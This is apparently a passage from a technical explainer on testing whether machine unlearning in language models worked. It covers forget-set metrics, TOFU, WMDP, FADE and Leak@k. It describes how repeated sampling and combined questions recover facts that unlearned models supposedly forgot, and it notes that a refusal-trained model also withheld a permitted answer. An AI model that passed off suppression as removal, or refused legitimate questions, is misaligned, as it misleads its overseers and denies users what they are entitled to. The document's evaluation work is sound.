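# Testing whether machine unlearning has worked: why scores on the forget set can mislead

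## What unlearning is for and how its success is scored

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data, or knowledge learned from that data, from a machine-learning model after it has been trained. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in huge collections of text. What such a model learns is spread over billions of numerical parameters, and no parameter corresponds to a single document. To remove a document's influence, an engineer therefore has to change the parameters and then test whether the change worked.

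Some reasons for unlearning are legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals demand the erasure of their personal data, and *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), lists it among the rules that create a need for unlearning. The survey also mentions the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Other reasons concern safety. For example, a developer may want to remove knowledge from a public model that would help someone build a weapon.

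The *forget set* is the data that a method has to remove. The *retain set* is the data whose influence should stay. The *retrained model* is the model that training again without the forget set would produce, and it is the usual standard of comparison. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines unlearning as making a model behave like the retrained one. The *removal target* is everything the requester wants removed. The forget set is sometimes the whole removal target, but often it is only a sample, because nobody can list the rest.

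Retraining a model without a document would settle most arguments about whether the document's influence is gone, since the new model would never have seen it. But Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. A company that relied on retraining would also have to repeat it each time someone invoked the right to be forgotten, as Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) noted in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. SISA training, from 2021, is a less expensive exact method. Engineers split the data into shards and train a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion affects only the sub-models whose shard held the document. SISA gave large speedups on image and tabular data, but Lizzo and Heck judge it rarely practical for large language models because of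 the storage and special training pipeline it requires. It also doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

Researchers therefore approximate retraining by giving the finished model a short round of further training (*fine-tuning*) meant to undo the forget set's influence. This approximation needs checking, but because retraining takes too much compute, the tester has no retrained model to compare against. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors usually cannot access a proprietary model's training data. The tester does have the unlearned model and the forget set.

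### Two requests under one name

In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish two goals that are both called unlearning. *Data-level unlearning* aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on particular records. *Knowledge-level unlearning* aims to remove the knowledge or ability that those records represent.

Removing a personal record is the standard case of data-level unlearning. Jang and colleagues cite the chatbot Iruda, which was the subject of a lawsuit in 2021 after it produced the exact home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. Suppose a model's training data included a page with a woman's address and account number, and she asks for the page to be removed. The goal is a model that behaves as if the page had never been there. If her address also appears in a public register that remains in the training data, a retrained model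 may still produce it. That is acceptable by this standard, though she may still object. Because the request covers only the page, it is right to measure the model on that page. The tester also needs to estimate how a model that never saw the page would score on it, since any competent model predicts stock phrases and common street names fairly well.

Copyright and safety requests tend to be of the other kind. A publisher who wants a novel removed from a model probably cares about more than its exact sentences, but it is hard to say how much more. Qiu and colleagues ask whether unlearning the Harry Potter books should also remove what the model learned from wikis and blogs about them. The goal is clearer for hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sets out to remove knowledge that would help with biological attacks and cyberattacks, and describes the task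 as unlearning a whole distribution of knowledge from limited samples of it. A model that fails to recite the sampled papers but can still explain the same techniques is no safer.

For requests like these, the retrained model is no longer a reliable standard. If textbooks and forum posts in the retain set carry the same techniques as the listed papers, a model trained from scratch without those papers will still have largely the same expertise. Retraining would then meet the data-level definition without giving the person what they asked for. According to Qiu and colleagues, researchers usually turn a request about a person, a book or a capability into a request about samples by building a forget set of related texts. The forget set then differs from the removal target, and of the two, the method is given only the forget set.

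### How the methods change a model

Three methods come up again and again in the experiments on evaluation, and their mechanics matter for what a score can mean.

*Gradient ascent* is ordinary training run backwards. In training, the optimiser looks at a piece of text, computes the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, and adjusts the parameters to make that loss smaller. Gradient ascent flips the sign and minimises

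$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

an average over the forget set $D_F$, so each step pushes the probability of the forget-set text down. Jang and colleagues applied it to models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Their targets were passages of 200 tokens from a public collection of training text that is fairly easy to extract, and they scored the result on those same passages. The weakness of the method is that it has no floor. A log-probability can fall without limit, and the update does not shrink once the model has stopped predicting a passage. Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone and watched general performance drop quickly to zero while the outputs turned to gibberish, which they named catastrophic collapse.

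*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) is their repair. It borrows from a technique for training models on human preferences, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. NPO treats every forget-set text as a rejected answer and drops the preferred one. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

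where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a setting above zero. Differentiating shows what this buys. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$, the weight is 1, and the two methods take the same step. With $\beta = 1$, a text whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value gets a weight of about 0.02, so the optimiser nearly stops pushing on it. As $\beta$ goes to zero the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. In the authors' experiments NPO-based methods gave reasonable results even when the forget set was half of the fine-tuning data, where earlier methods had trouble at a tenth.

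*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works inside the model instead of on its output. At each layer a language model turns the text so far into a long vector of numbers, its *activations*. RMU trains the model so that forget-set text produces a meaningless vector at a chosen layer. Leaving out the averaging over tokens, the loss that Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, give for it is

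$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_F}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_R}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2 .$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation vector, $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the same vector in the original model, $u$ is a random direction drawn once before unlearning starts, and $c$ sets how far to push. The second term keeps the model's activations on the retain set $D_R$ close to their original values. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) also describes an adaptive version that scales the push to the length of the original vector. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses RMU as a baseline. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression, meaning that the model may still encode the knowledge even though its outputs stop showing it. They class gradient ascent and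 NPO as attempts at removal, but add that a growing body of research casts doubt on whether those methods achieve it.

In each of these losses, the forgetting term is an average over $D_F$, so the optimiser gets no signal about the rest of the removal target. Any effect on the rest comes through generalisation, which might be strong or close to nil.

### How the scores work

Papers report scores for both forgetting and general usefulness, because forgetting alone is easy. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "I don't know" to every question. Most forgetting scores fall into five types.

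The simplest score is the loss or the *probability* itself, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over the forget set. Gradient ascent directly lowers almost exactly this quantity, so a low probability shows little more than that the optimiser worked.

*ROUGE* measures how much of the wording of a reference answer appears in the model's reply to a question from the forget set. In the variant ROUGE-L recall, the score is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, divided by the length of the reference. In an invented example, the reference is "She was born in Oslo in 1951" and the model answers "She was born in Bergen in 1948". Five of the seven words match in order, so the answer scores 71% even though both facts are wrong. Dorna and colleagues warn that an answer can score high because of the parts that have nothing to do with the target fact. This can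 make it look as if the model still knows something it doesn't, which is the opposite of the error that causes most of the trouble in this field.

*Memorization and extraction* scores look at whether the model can continue a forget-set text. Memorization accuracy, which Jang and colleagues used, feeds the model each prefix of a passage and counts how often its top guess for the next token is the true one:

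$$\text{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\left\{\arg\max\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\right\},$$

with $T$ the number of tokens. Extraction strength instead asks how much of the text the model needs as a hint before it reproduces the rest, $\text{ES} = 1 - k/|y|$, where $k$ is the shortest sufficient prefix and $|y|$ the full length. A model that needs the first 10 tokens of a 40-token passage scores 0.75. Extraction likelihood, which Jang and colleagues introduced, lets the model write a continuation from every possible prefix and averages the overlap with the true remainder. They also fixed a sensible stopping point. A passage counts as forgotten when its extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy are no higher than the average for text that the model never trained on. That is a rough substitute for the retrained model, and a reasonable one for a data-level request.

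*Membership inference* attacks try to guess from a model's behaviour whether a given passage was in its training data. A common one, Min-K% Prob, keeps only the $k$ per cent of tokens in a passage that the model found least likely and averages their log-probabilities:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $E$ is that set of unlikely tokens. Unfamiliar text tends to contain a few real surprises, so a high average counts as a sign of membership. The tester compares forget-set passages with passages that the model certainly never saw. If unlearning has worked, the attack should separate the two groups no better than a coin toss. This needs unseen text that resembles the forget set in every other way, and Dorna and colleagues note how hard such text is to come by. Qiu and colleagues report a broader complaint, that membership inference is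 unsuitable for large language models because it typically requires training many auxiliary models. That objection does not reach Min-K%, which runs on the unlearned model alone. The problem of finding comparable unseen text does.

*Multiple-choice accuracy* is the usual score for hazardous knowledge. The WMDP benchmark has several thousand four-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber threats, and the option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues used a method related to RMU that pushes activations from "expert" towards "novice" rather than in a random direction. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. It also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory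 virology, which was supposed to be kept.

Jia and colleagues observe that all such metrics share one form,

$$\text{Eval}(\hat\theta, D_F),$$

a function of the unlearned model $\hat\theta$ and the forget set. For probability and memorization accuracy that is plain from the formulas. ROUGE and multiple-choice accuracy replace $D_F$ with questions and answers that someone wrote from it. More searching tests fit as well. One retrains the unlearned model on part of the forget set, to see whether the knowledge comes back quickly, and then computes the loss on the forget set. Another applies the model's output step to its middle layers, in case the knowledge survives there, and again looks at the loss on the forget set. The fit is loosest for metrics that bring in a third ingredient, such as the unseen passages of a membership test or a retrained model whose outputs serve as the standard. The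 extra ingredient calibrates the score, but the text under examination is still the forget set. A score of this form is a *forget-set metric*.

WMDP's unlearning method never trains on the questions used to score it. Its forget set for biology is a collection of research papers, which experts used to help write the questions. This is a harder test than asking about the same sentences again, so it gives better evidence, but it still tests only what the chosen papers cover.

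### A constructed example

A forget-set score can greatly overstate how much of the target knowledge a model has lost, as this invented example shows. A developer wants a model to lose 1,000 facts about a hazardous technique. Nobody can list them all, so the forget set contains 200. Before unlearning, the model answers 90% of four-choice questions correctly on both the listed and the unlisted facts. Afterwards, its accuracy is 25% on the listed facts and 80% on the unlisted ones.

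| | Facts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed (forget set) | 200 | 90% | 25% | 50 |
| Unlisted | 800 | 90% | 80% | 640 |
| Whole removal target | 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 690 |

The forget-set metric is 25%, exactly what guessing would give, so the developer would conclude that the knowledge is gone. But accuracy over the whole removal target is 69%, and most of the knowledge remains even after correcting for lucky guesses. If the model either knows a fact or picks one of the four options at random, an accuracy of 90% before unlearning means that it knew about 867 of the 1,000 facts. After unlearning, it still knows about 587 of them, or two thirds of what it knew before.

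This is *false assurance*: a metric that indicates successful removal while the removal target is still in the model. How large the error is depends on two things, the share $s$ of the target that the forget set lists and the difference between accuracy on unlisted facts ($a_U$) and listed facts ($a_L$):

$$\text{true accuracy} - \text{metric} = (1-s)(a_U - a_L).$$

Here the error is $0.8 \times 55$, or 44 percentage points. With 800 facts on the list and the same two accuracies, it would be 11. If the method generalised perfectly, so that accuracy on the unlisted facts also fell to 25%, the error would be zero however short the list was. Forget-set metrics are therefore right even for knowledge-level requests whenever removal spreads evenly from the listed facts to the rest, but they contain no information about whether it did.

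Now suppose the request had been data-level, where the 200 facts were 200 people's records and the other 800 belonged to people who had made no request. A model retrained without the 200 records would guess on those and still score 90% on the others. The score of 25% on the 200 records would then be correct, and the removal would be a success. But the fall from 90% to 80% on the other 800, which was too small for the earlier request, would be collateral damage. The same model fails the first request by removing too little and falls short on the second by removing too much. Its forget-set score is 25% in both cases, so the score cannot distinguish them.

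In ordinary machine learning, engineers routinely guard against this kind of mistake by setting aside part of the data before training and testing only on that part. A model that has merely memorised its training examples then does badly on the test. Jia and colleagues point out that unlearning has no natural counterpart. The forget set is the data to be removed, and the developer has no second set of examples from the same removal target, because any extra examples would already be in the forget set.

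Dorna and colleagues argue that when a benchmark targets a known forget set, it is legitimate to tune a method by checking it repeatedly against that set, since erasing that set is the whole job. Even so, they replaced the exact training questions that TOFU, a popular benchmark of invented author profiles, uses for scoring with paraphrases, because reusing those questions could inflate the results. Their argument holds up well for data-level requests, but for knowledge-level requests it assumes that erasing the forget set also removes the knowledge, which is what the test is supposed to find out.

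A benchmark's builders can hold back some questions to test generalisation. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from WMDP because they were too sensitive to publish, then used them as a private test. Both of their models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This is evidence of generalisation, although the private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones and so may be closer to the forget set than the rest of the hazardous knowledge is. Most developers have no held-out set like this. Jia and colleagues propose building one, a *surrogate dataset* of text that shares no sentence with the forget set but contains knowledge a model could learn from it. Dorna and colleagues instead test the metrics for faithfulness and robustness, using models whose training data they control.

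## Fictional authors: scores that depend on one reference answer

In the example of the 1,000 hazardous facts, the score misled the developer because 800 of the facts were missing from the forget set. A forget-set metric can also mislead when the set is complete, because a fact can be stated in many ways and most metrics check the model against only one of them. TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, is useful for studying this problem because its forget set contains everything the model is supposed to forget.

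### A benchmark of people who do not exist

In *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. A tester first fine-tunes a language model on all 4,000 pairs. An unlearning method then has to remove what the model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) while preserving what it learned about the others. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

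A model can learn about an invented person only from the fine-tuning data, whereas it may have learned a fact about a real person from any number of web pages, which nobody can list in full. For invented people, a data-level request to remove the records is therefore equivalent to a knowledge-level request to remove what the model learned from them. Producing the retrained model also takes little compute, because the tester only has to fine-tune the same base model on the remaining authors.

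Maini and colleagues wanted models to know nothing about the fictional authors before training. In a trial run with 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". The researchers therefore specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in the prompt, and took words for the titles from a list of real books. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a ROUGE-L score of 0.36 on the question-answer pairs before training on them, and 0.98 afterwards. A model can score 0.36 just by sharing wording with the reference answers, so a good unlearning method should not drive this score to zero.

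### Truth ratio and forget quality

Fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. To avoid scoring that sentence, Maini and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a paraphrase of each true answer and for five false answers on the same template. If the paraphrase names historical fiction as an author's main genre, a false answer might name romance. The *truth ratio* for a question $q$ is

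$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $\tilde a$ is the paraphrase, the $\hat a_i$ are the false answers and $|a|$ is an answer's length in tokens. The exponent turns the probability of a whole sentence into an average per token, so that long answers don't lose out.

In an invented example, the paraphrase has a per-token probability of 0.60 and the false answers have 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. The false answers average 0.12, so $R = 0.12/0.60 = 0.2$, which means the paraphrase is five times as likely as the average false answer. If unlearning lowers the paraphrase to 0.15 and leaves the false answers unchanged, $R$ rises to 0.8, close to the value of 1 at which the two are equally likely.

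No single value of $R$ counts as success, because a model that has never met the author may still find historical fiction more plausible than romance. *Forget quality* deals with this by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. The tester computes $R$ on every forget-set question for both models and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \sup_r \left|F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{retrained}}(r)\right|.$$

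The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test converts $D$ into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. Higher values are better, and many papers report the logarithm. On the 10% forget set, Maini and colleagues got a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ when they compared a retrained model with one trained on all the authors.

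The result depends heavily on the number of questions. With a gap of $D = 0.15$, the p-value is about 0.77 on the 1% forget set, which has 40 questions, and the unlearned model passes easily. On the 10% set, which has 400 questions, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0002 and the model fails. A high forget quality means only that the test found no difference, and with 40 questions it could miss a fairly large one.

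That hardly mattered in early 2024, because none of the four methods in the original paper reached the passing p-value of 0.05 on the 1% set, even after ten rounds of training. On the larger sets, the models that scored well had become unusable. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set, close to the maximum of 1. It also noted that older methods had much lower ROUGE scores than the retrained model on the larger forget sets, because their answers were mostly nonsense.

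### Good scores and surviving answers

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove the 1% forget set from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The logarithm of forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still answered questions from the forget set word for word, including one about an author whose father was a florist and mother a game developer. When the researchers scored the model against the original answers instead of paraphrases, the score fell to −31.05.

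The score improved when it shouldn't have, but the model still fails by a wide margin, since its score is −5.03 and a p-value of 0.05 has a base-10 logarithm of about −1.3. This weakens the evidence against forget quality, though the word-for-word answers are still a problem. The −31.05 must come from a different logarithm or a different number of questions, because the lowest possible base-10 value with 40 questions for each model is about −22.7.

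Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, describe a model that still gave a fact after it had stopped using the reference wording. They applied NPO to a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with the 10% forget set. One question was which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. The reference answer was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning, the model replied "She mainly writes in English."

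| Score for this question | Before NPO | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the listed answer | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Truth ratio, inverted | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Truth ratio $R$ as defined above | 0.37 | 0.66 |

The paper reports the truth ratio as $1 - R$, so that a lower value means more forgetting on all three of its scores. The last row converts it back to $R$.

Each score moved in the direction that suggests unlearning worked. ROUGE-L fell because the new reply shares only "writes", "in" and "English" with the 13-word reference answer. Probability fell because it measures only how likely the model is to produce that one sentence. The truth ratio should do better because it is meant to catch a model that has lost the wording but kept the fact. However, it also relies on a single sentence, a paraphrase of the reference.

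English is an easy guess, though, and a model that had never heard of Hsiao Yun-Hwa might well give the same answer, so one reply can't show whether the model remembered or guessed. In the same experiment, gradient ascent reduced another answer to the word "always" repeated, and all three scores fell to zero. Zero is a perfect result on these measures, even though the model can no longer answer in sentences.

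### Where the probability goes

Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the rephrasing to what they call the *squeezing effect*. Because the probabilities of all possible replies to a question add up to one, a method that lowers the probability of the listed answer must raise the total probability of the others. The most likely of those often state the same fact in other words.

In an invented example, the listed answer names English and has a probability of 0.90 before unlearning. Rephrasings that also name English have a total probability of 0.06, and wrong answers, which name another language, have 0.04. Unlearning cuts the listed answer to 0.01, and the others grow in proportion, to 0.59 for the rephrasings and 0.40 for the wrong answers. The score on the listed answer has dropped by 99%, but the model still names the right language 60% of the time.

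The training step can make this worse. At each position in a reply, the model assigns every token $v$ a number $z_v$ and converts these numbers into probabilities $\pi_v$. If the numbers could move freely, one step of gradient ascent of size $\eta$ against the listed token $y$ would change them by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - \pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\,\pi_v \quad \text{for } v \neq y.$$

Each alternative token gains probability in proportion to what it already has, so the most likely alternative gains the most. In a real model, the tokens share parameters, and the probabilities shift less predictably.

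To check the idea, the researchers collected varied replies from the original model and sorted them into three bands by probability. A second language model rated how close each reply was in meaning to the original answer, and the most probable band was the closest. During unlearning, both gradient ascent and NPO at first made those replies even more probable. Under gradient ascent, their probability later collapsed along with everything else, while under NPO it stayed high. This fits NPO's design, because its loss has no term for the rephrasings, and its push against the listed answer fades once that answer has become improbable.

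In the same experiment, replies from the NPO model were considerably closer to the original answers than replies from a retrained model, which can only guess. So although the Hsiao Yun-Hwa reply may be a lucky guess, guessing doesn't account for the overall pattern.

The proposed remedy is to unlearn the model's most likely alternative answers as well. One version, BS-T, works on single tokens. Ordinary unlearning lowers the probability of only the token listed in the forget set, while BS-T applies part of the penalty to the model's $k$ most likely tokens at that position. The other version, BS-S, samples whole high-confidence replies from the model and adds them to the forget set.

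The gain is small by the usual metrics. On the 8-billion-parameter model with the 10% forget set, BS-S had a combined forgetting score (higher is better) of 0.58, while NPO and the retrained model both had 0.57. On the 1% set, BS-S scored 0.37, NPO 0.31 and the retrained model 0.53. The combined score includes the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrase, so it has some of the blind spots that the method is meant to address.

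BS-T and BS-S have a clearer lead when a language model judges the replies. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate each reply from 0 to 5 on how naturally it reads and on how far it differs from the original answer. A reply that just repeats "always" scores poorly on naturalness, and "She mainly writes in English" scores poorly on difference. Both new methods beat the older ones on both ratings, for one model and one forget-set size. But the difference rating rewards any reply far from the original, whether or not a retrained model would have given it.

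### A right answer in the wrong language

A reference answer is also written in one language. For *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 40 people with seven attributes each, such as birthday, religion and education. They wrote question-answer pairs about them in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, 1,400 in total. They fine-tuned Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, and Qwen2, a multilingual model, until both answered the questions almost perfectly. Then they ran gradient ascent on the English forget set alone.

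Qwen2's ROUGE-L score on the forgotten people fell to zero in English, German, Korean and Russian, but was still 0.64 in Chinese. A tester who used only the English forget set would have reported complete removal.

The retain set scores revealed the problem. They were also zero in English, German and Russian and almost zero in Korean, but 0.86 in Chinese. The model had started answering in Chinese regardless of the question's language, a fault known as *language confusion*. A Chinese sentence shares no words with an English reference, so a correct reply counts as forgotten. The difference between 0.86 and 0.64 suggests that Qwen2 did lose some of the targeted facts, but far from all of them.

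To measure the fault, Hwang and colleagues cut each reply into overlapping fragments of three to six units, run a language detector on each fragment and report the percentage in a language other than the question's. Averaged over the five languages, the figure was 79.14% for Qwen2 and 0.27% for Llama 2. Llama 2's scores therefore measured what they were meant to, and they showed that unlearning in English removed less in the other languages than in English.

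The paper recommends metrics that judge a reply's content in any language, and a language model can serve as the judge. These metrics don't depend on one wording. However, judging one reply per question still reveals little about the other replies the tested model might give.

### Comparing whole distributions

Cho and colleagues drop the reference answer altogether. Their measure, *Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence* (FADE), compares everything the unlearned model might say with everything the retrained model might say. For a question $c$,

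$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{r}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{r}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{u}}(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{u}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{u}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{r}}(x \mid c)}\right],$$

where $p_{\text{r}}$ is the retrained model and $p_{\text{u}}$ the unlearned one. In practice the tester samples 100 replies from each model and checks how probable the other model finds them. The first term is large when the unlearned model has stopped saying things that an ignorant model would say. The second is large when the unlearned model says things that an ignorant model wouldn't. Identical models score zero.

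Two retrained models won't match exactly either, because training involves chance. So the researchers trained three models on the same data with different random seeds and used the FADE between them as the realistic target. None of the five unlearning methods they tried on TOFU came near that target. NPO levelled off well above it, and gradient ascent moved further from the retrained model as unlearning continued.

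For example, when asked for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the three retrained models produce similar guesses. All three assign a fairly high probability to the reply that he is a respected dermatologist in Taipei. One assigns a probability of about 30% to the reply that he is a professional videographer, while the NPO model assigns that reply a probability of about one in a hundred billion. The NPO model instead generates rambling text about hairdressers and electricians, and the gradient-ascent model repeats the word "narratives". A model trained to prefer refusals replies that its understanding "doesn't cover that subject", which a retrained model would almost never generate.

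None of these replies reveals the father's profession. FADE measures how far the unlearned model is from a retrained one, whatever the cause, so a high value may come from leftover knowledge, gibberish or a polite refusal. The tester has to read the replies to find out which. Matching the retrained model is the right standard for a data-level request, but someone who wants dangerous knowledge gone would probably be happy with the refusal.

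The same pattern appears in image generators. Cho and colleagues tested methods that remove an artist's style, and one of them, ESD, passed a style classifier every time for Van Gogh. Its FADE was 209, against 108 for the model before unlearning and about 2 between two retrained models. The retrained models responded to Van Gogh requests with images in a wrong but consistent style, while ESD's images had hardly any style. Someone who noticed this could work out which artist the developer had removed.

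Like forget quality, FADE has the practical drawback of needing a retrained model. Producing one takes little compute on TOFU, but for a commercial model it requires the full retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid. Researchers can therefore use FADE to show that their methods miss the target on a benchmark, but a company can't use it to check whether its own deletion worked.

### Asking the same question 128 times

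In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that needs only the unlearned model and the true answers. Most benchmarks score one reply per question, produced by *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Chatbots usually sample instead, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities. Greedy decoding never picks a token with a 5% probability if another is more likely, but with sampling, a user who keeps asking will soon see it. Once the first word of a sensitive answer comes up by chance, the model often completes the rest with high confidence.

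Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ replies,

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right],$$

where $S_j$ measures how fully reply $j$ gives away the true answer. For TOFU the researchers score a reply 1 if a separate language model finds that it implies the true answer, and 0 otherwise, which takes care of rephrasings. They draw $n = 200$ replies to each question. If $c$ of them leak, the estimate is

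$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of 200 replies leak, leak@1 is 0.01 and leak@128 is 0.87, so a model that looks almost clean on one reply can still be very likely to leak to someone who asks for many.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) also sampled many replies. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe this earlier work as averaging over the replies, which estimates the risk from a typical reply but understates the risk from a user who keeps asking.

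These are some of their results on TOFU's 10% forget set, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and unrestricted sampling.

| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE (the authors' own method) | 0.001 | 0.041 |

NPO's score rises from 0.206 to 0.745 at 128 samples, but most of that final score is no evidence of leftover knowledge. The retrained model has never seen these fictional authors, and its score still rises from 0.169 to 0.622, because in 128 tries it guesses a father's profession or a writer's genre more often than not. The paper presents its results as evidence that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but NPO's rise looks like a severe leak only when the retrained model's score is left out.

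Even after that correction, NPO falls short of the retrained model. On a scale where the retrained model is 0% and the original model is 100%, NPO scores 31% with one sample and 47% with 128. Repeated sampling does reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in a single reply, but much less than one would infer from the raw figures.

The paper's opening example has the same problem. It is a question from MUSE-News, a benchmark built on BBC articles, about which bus number will replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The answer is 669. NPO's greedy reply was unrelated text, but the worst of 64 samples contained 669. So did the worst of 64 samples from the retrained model, perhaps because a number close to 666 is an obvious guess.

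Leak@k also depends largely on the sampling settings, so reports of the score are incomplete without them. *Top-p* limits the model to the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability, and *temperature* flattens or sharpens the probabilities. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with more samples when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, but grew quickly when top-p was 1. In one case, the worst of 128 NPO replies gave a false name for an author at top-p 0.2 and the true name at top-p 1.

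Like BS-S, RULE feeds the model's own output back into unlearning. It samples replies during training and adds the ones that leak to the forget set. Its leak@128 of 0.041 is by far the lowest in the table, and its score on the retain set was slightly higher than the original model's. But the retrained model, which never saw the fictional authors, has a leak@128 of 0.622, so RULE gives the true answers much less often than a model that never learned them. That overshoots a data-level request, though it would satisfy a requester who wants the facts never to come up. Leak@k alone would not have revealed the overshoot, because only the retrained model's score shows how often guessing succeeds.

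## Small changes to benchmark questions

Repeated sampling tests a model harder without changing the benchmark question. A tester can also edit the question. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, edited questions in several popular benchmarks and concluded that the scores are weak and sometimes misleading measures of progress.

They first checked how much the field depends on such scores. Of 72 papers from 2024 in a public reading list on unlearning, 82% judged success with two separate sets of questions, one about the forgotten material and one about material the model should keep. TOFU and WMDP accounted for 31% of the papers. The people who built these benchmarks had warned against relying on them. Li and colleagues, for instance, wrote that testing only on WMDP could give a false sense of safety, but at least four later papers still tested only on WMDP.

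Thaker and colleagues assume a user who types ordinary, coherent English questions on the benchmark's topic, has no access to the model's parameters and doesn't use software to search for strings that break it. A customer could therefore accidentally run into any failure they find.

Besides TOFU, they discuss benchmarks including WMDP and *Who's Harry Potter*. WMDP's retain questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on subjects from virology to abstract algebra. *Who's Harry Potter*, which Eldan and Russinovich released in 2023, has 300 questions about the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 grades the unlearned model's answers from 0 to 5, and standard reasoning tests measure the model's other abilities.

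### Two questions in one prompt

The simplest edit joins two TOFU questions. One asks for an author born in Astana in 1952, whom the unlearning method had to remove. The other asks for an author born in Accra in 1953, whom the model should still know. A retrained model made up a vague description of the first author and correctly named the second, Adwoa Ampomah.

Two unlearned models did worse. One had been trained through preference optimization to favour refusals. It replied that it wasn't sure it could help, so the user didn't get the answer about Ampomah either. The other used ECO, in which a separate classifier decides whether a prompt concerns forgotten material and, if so, corrupts the prompt's numerical encoding. The classifier didn't flag the pair, and the model named both authors.

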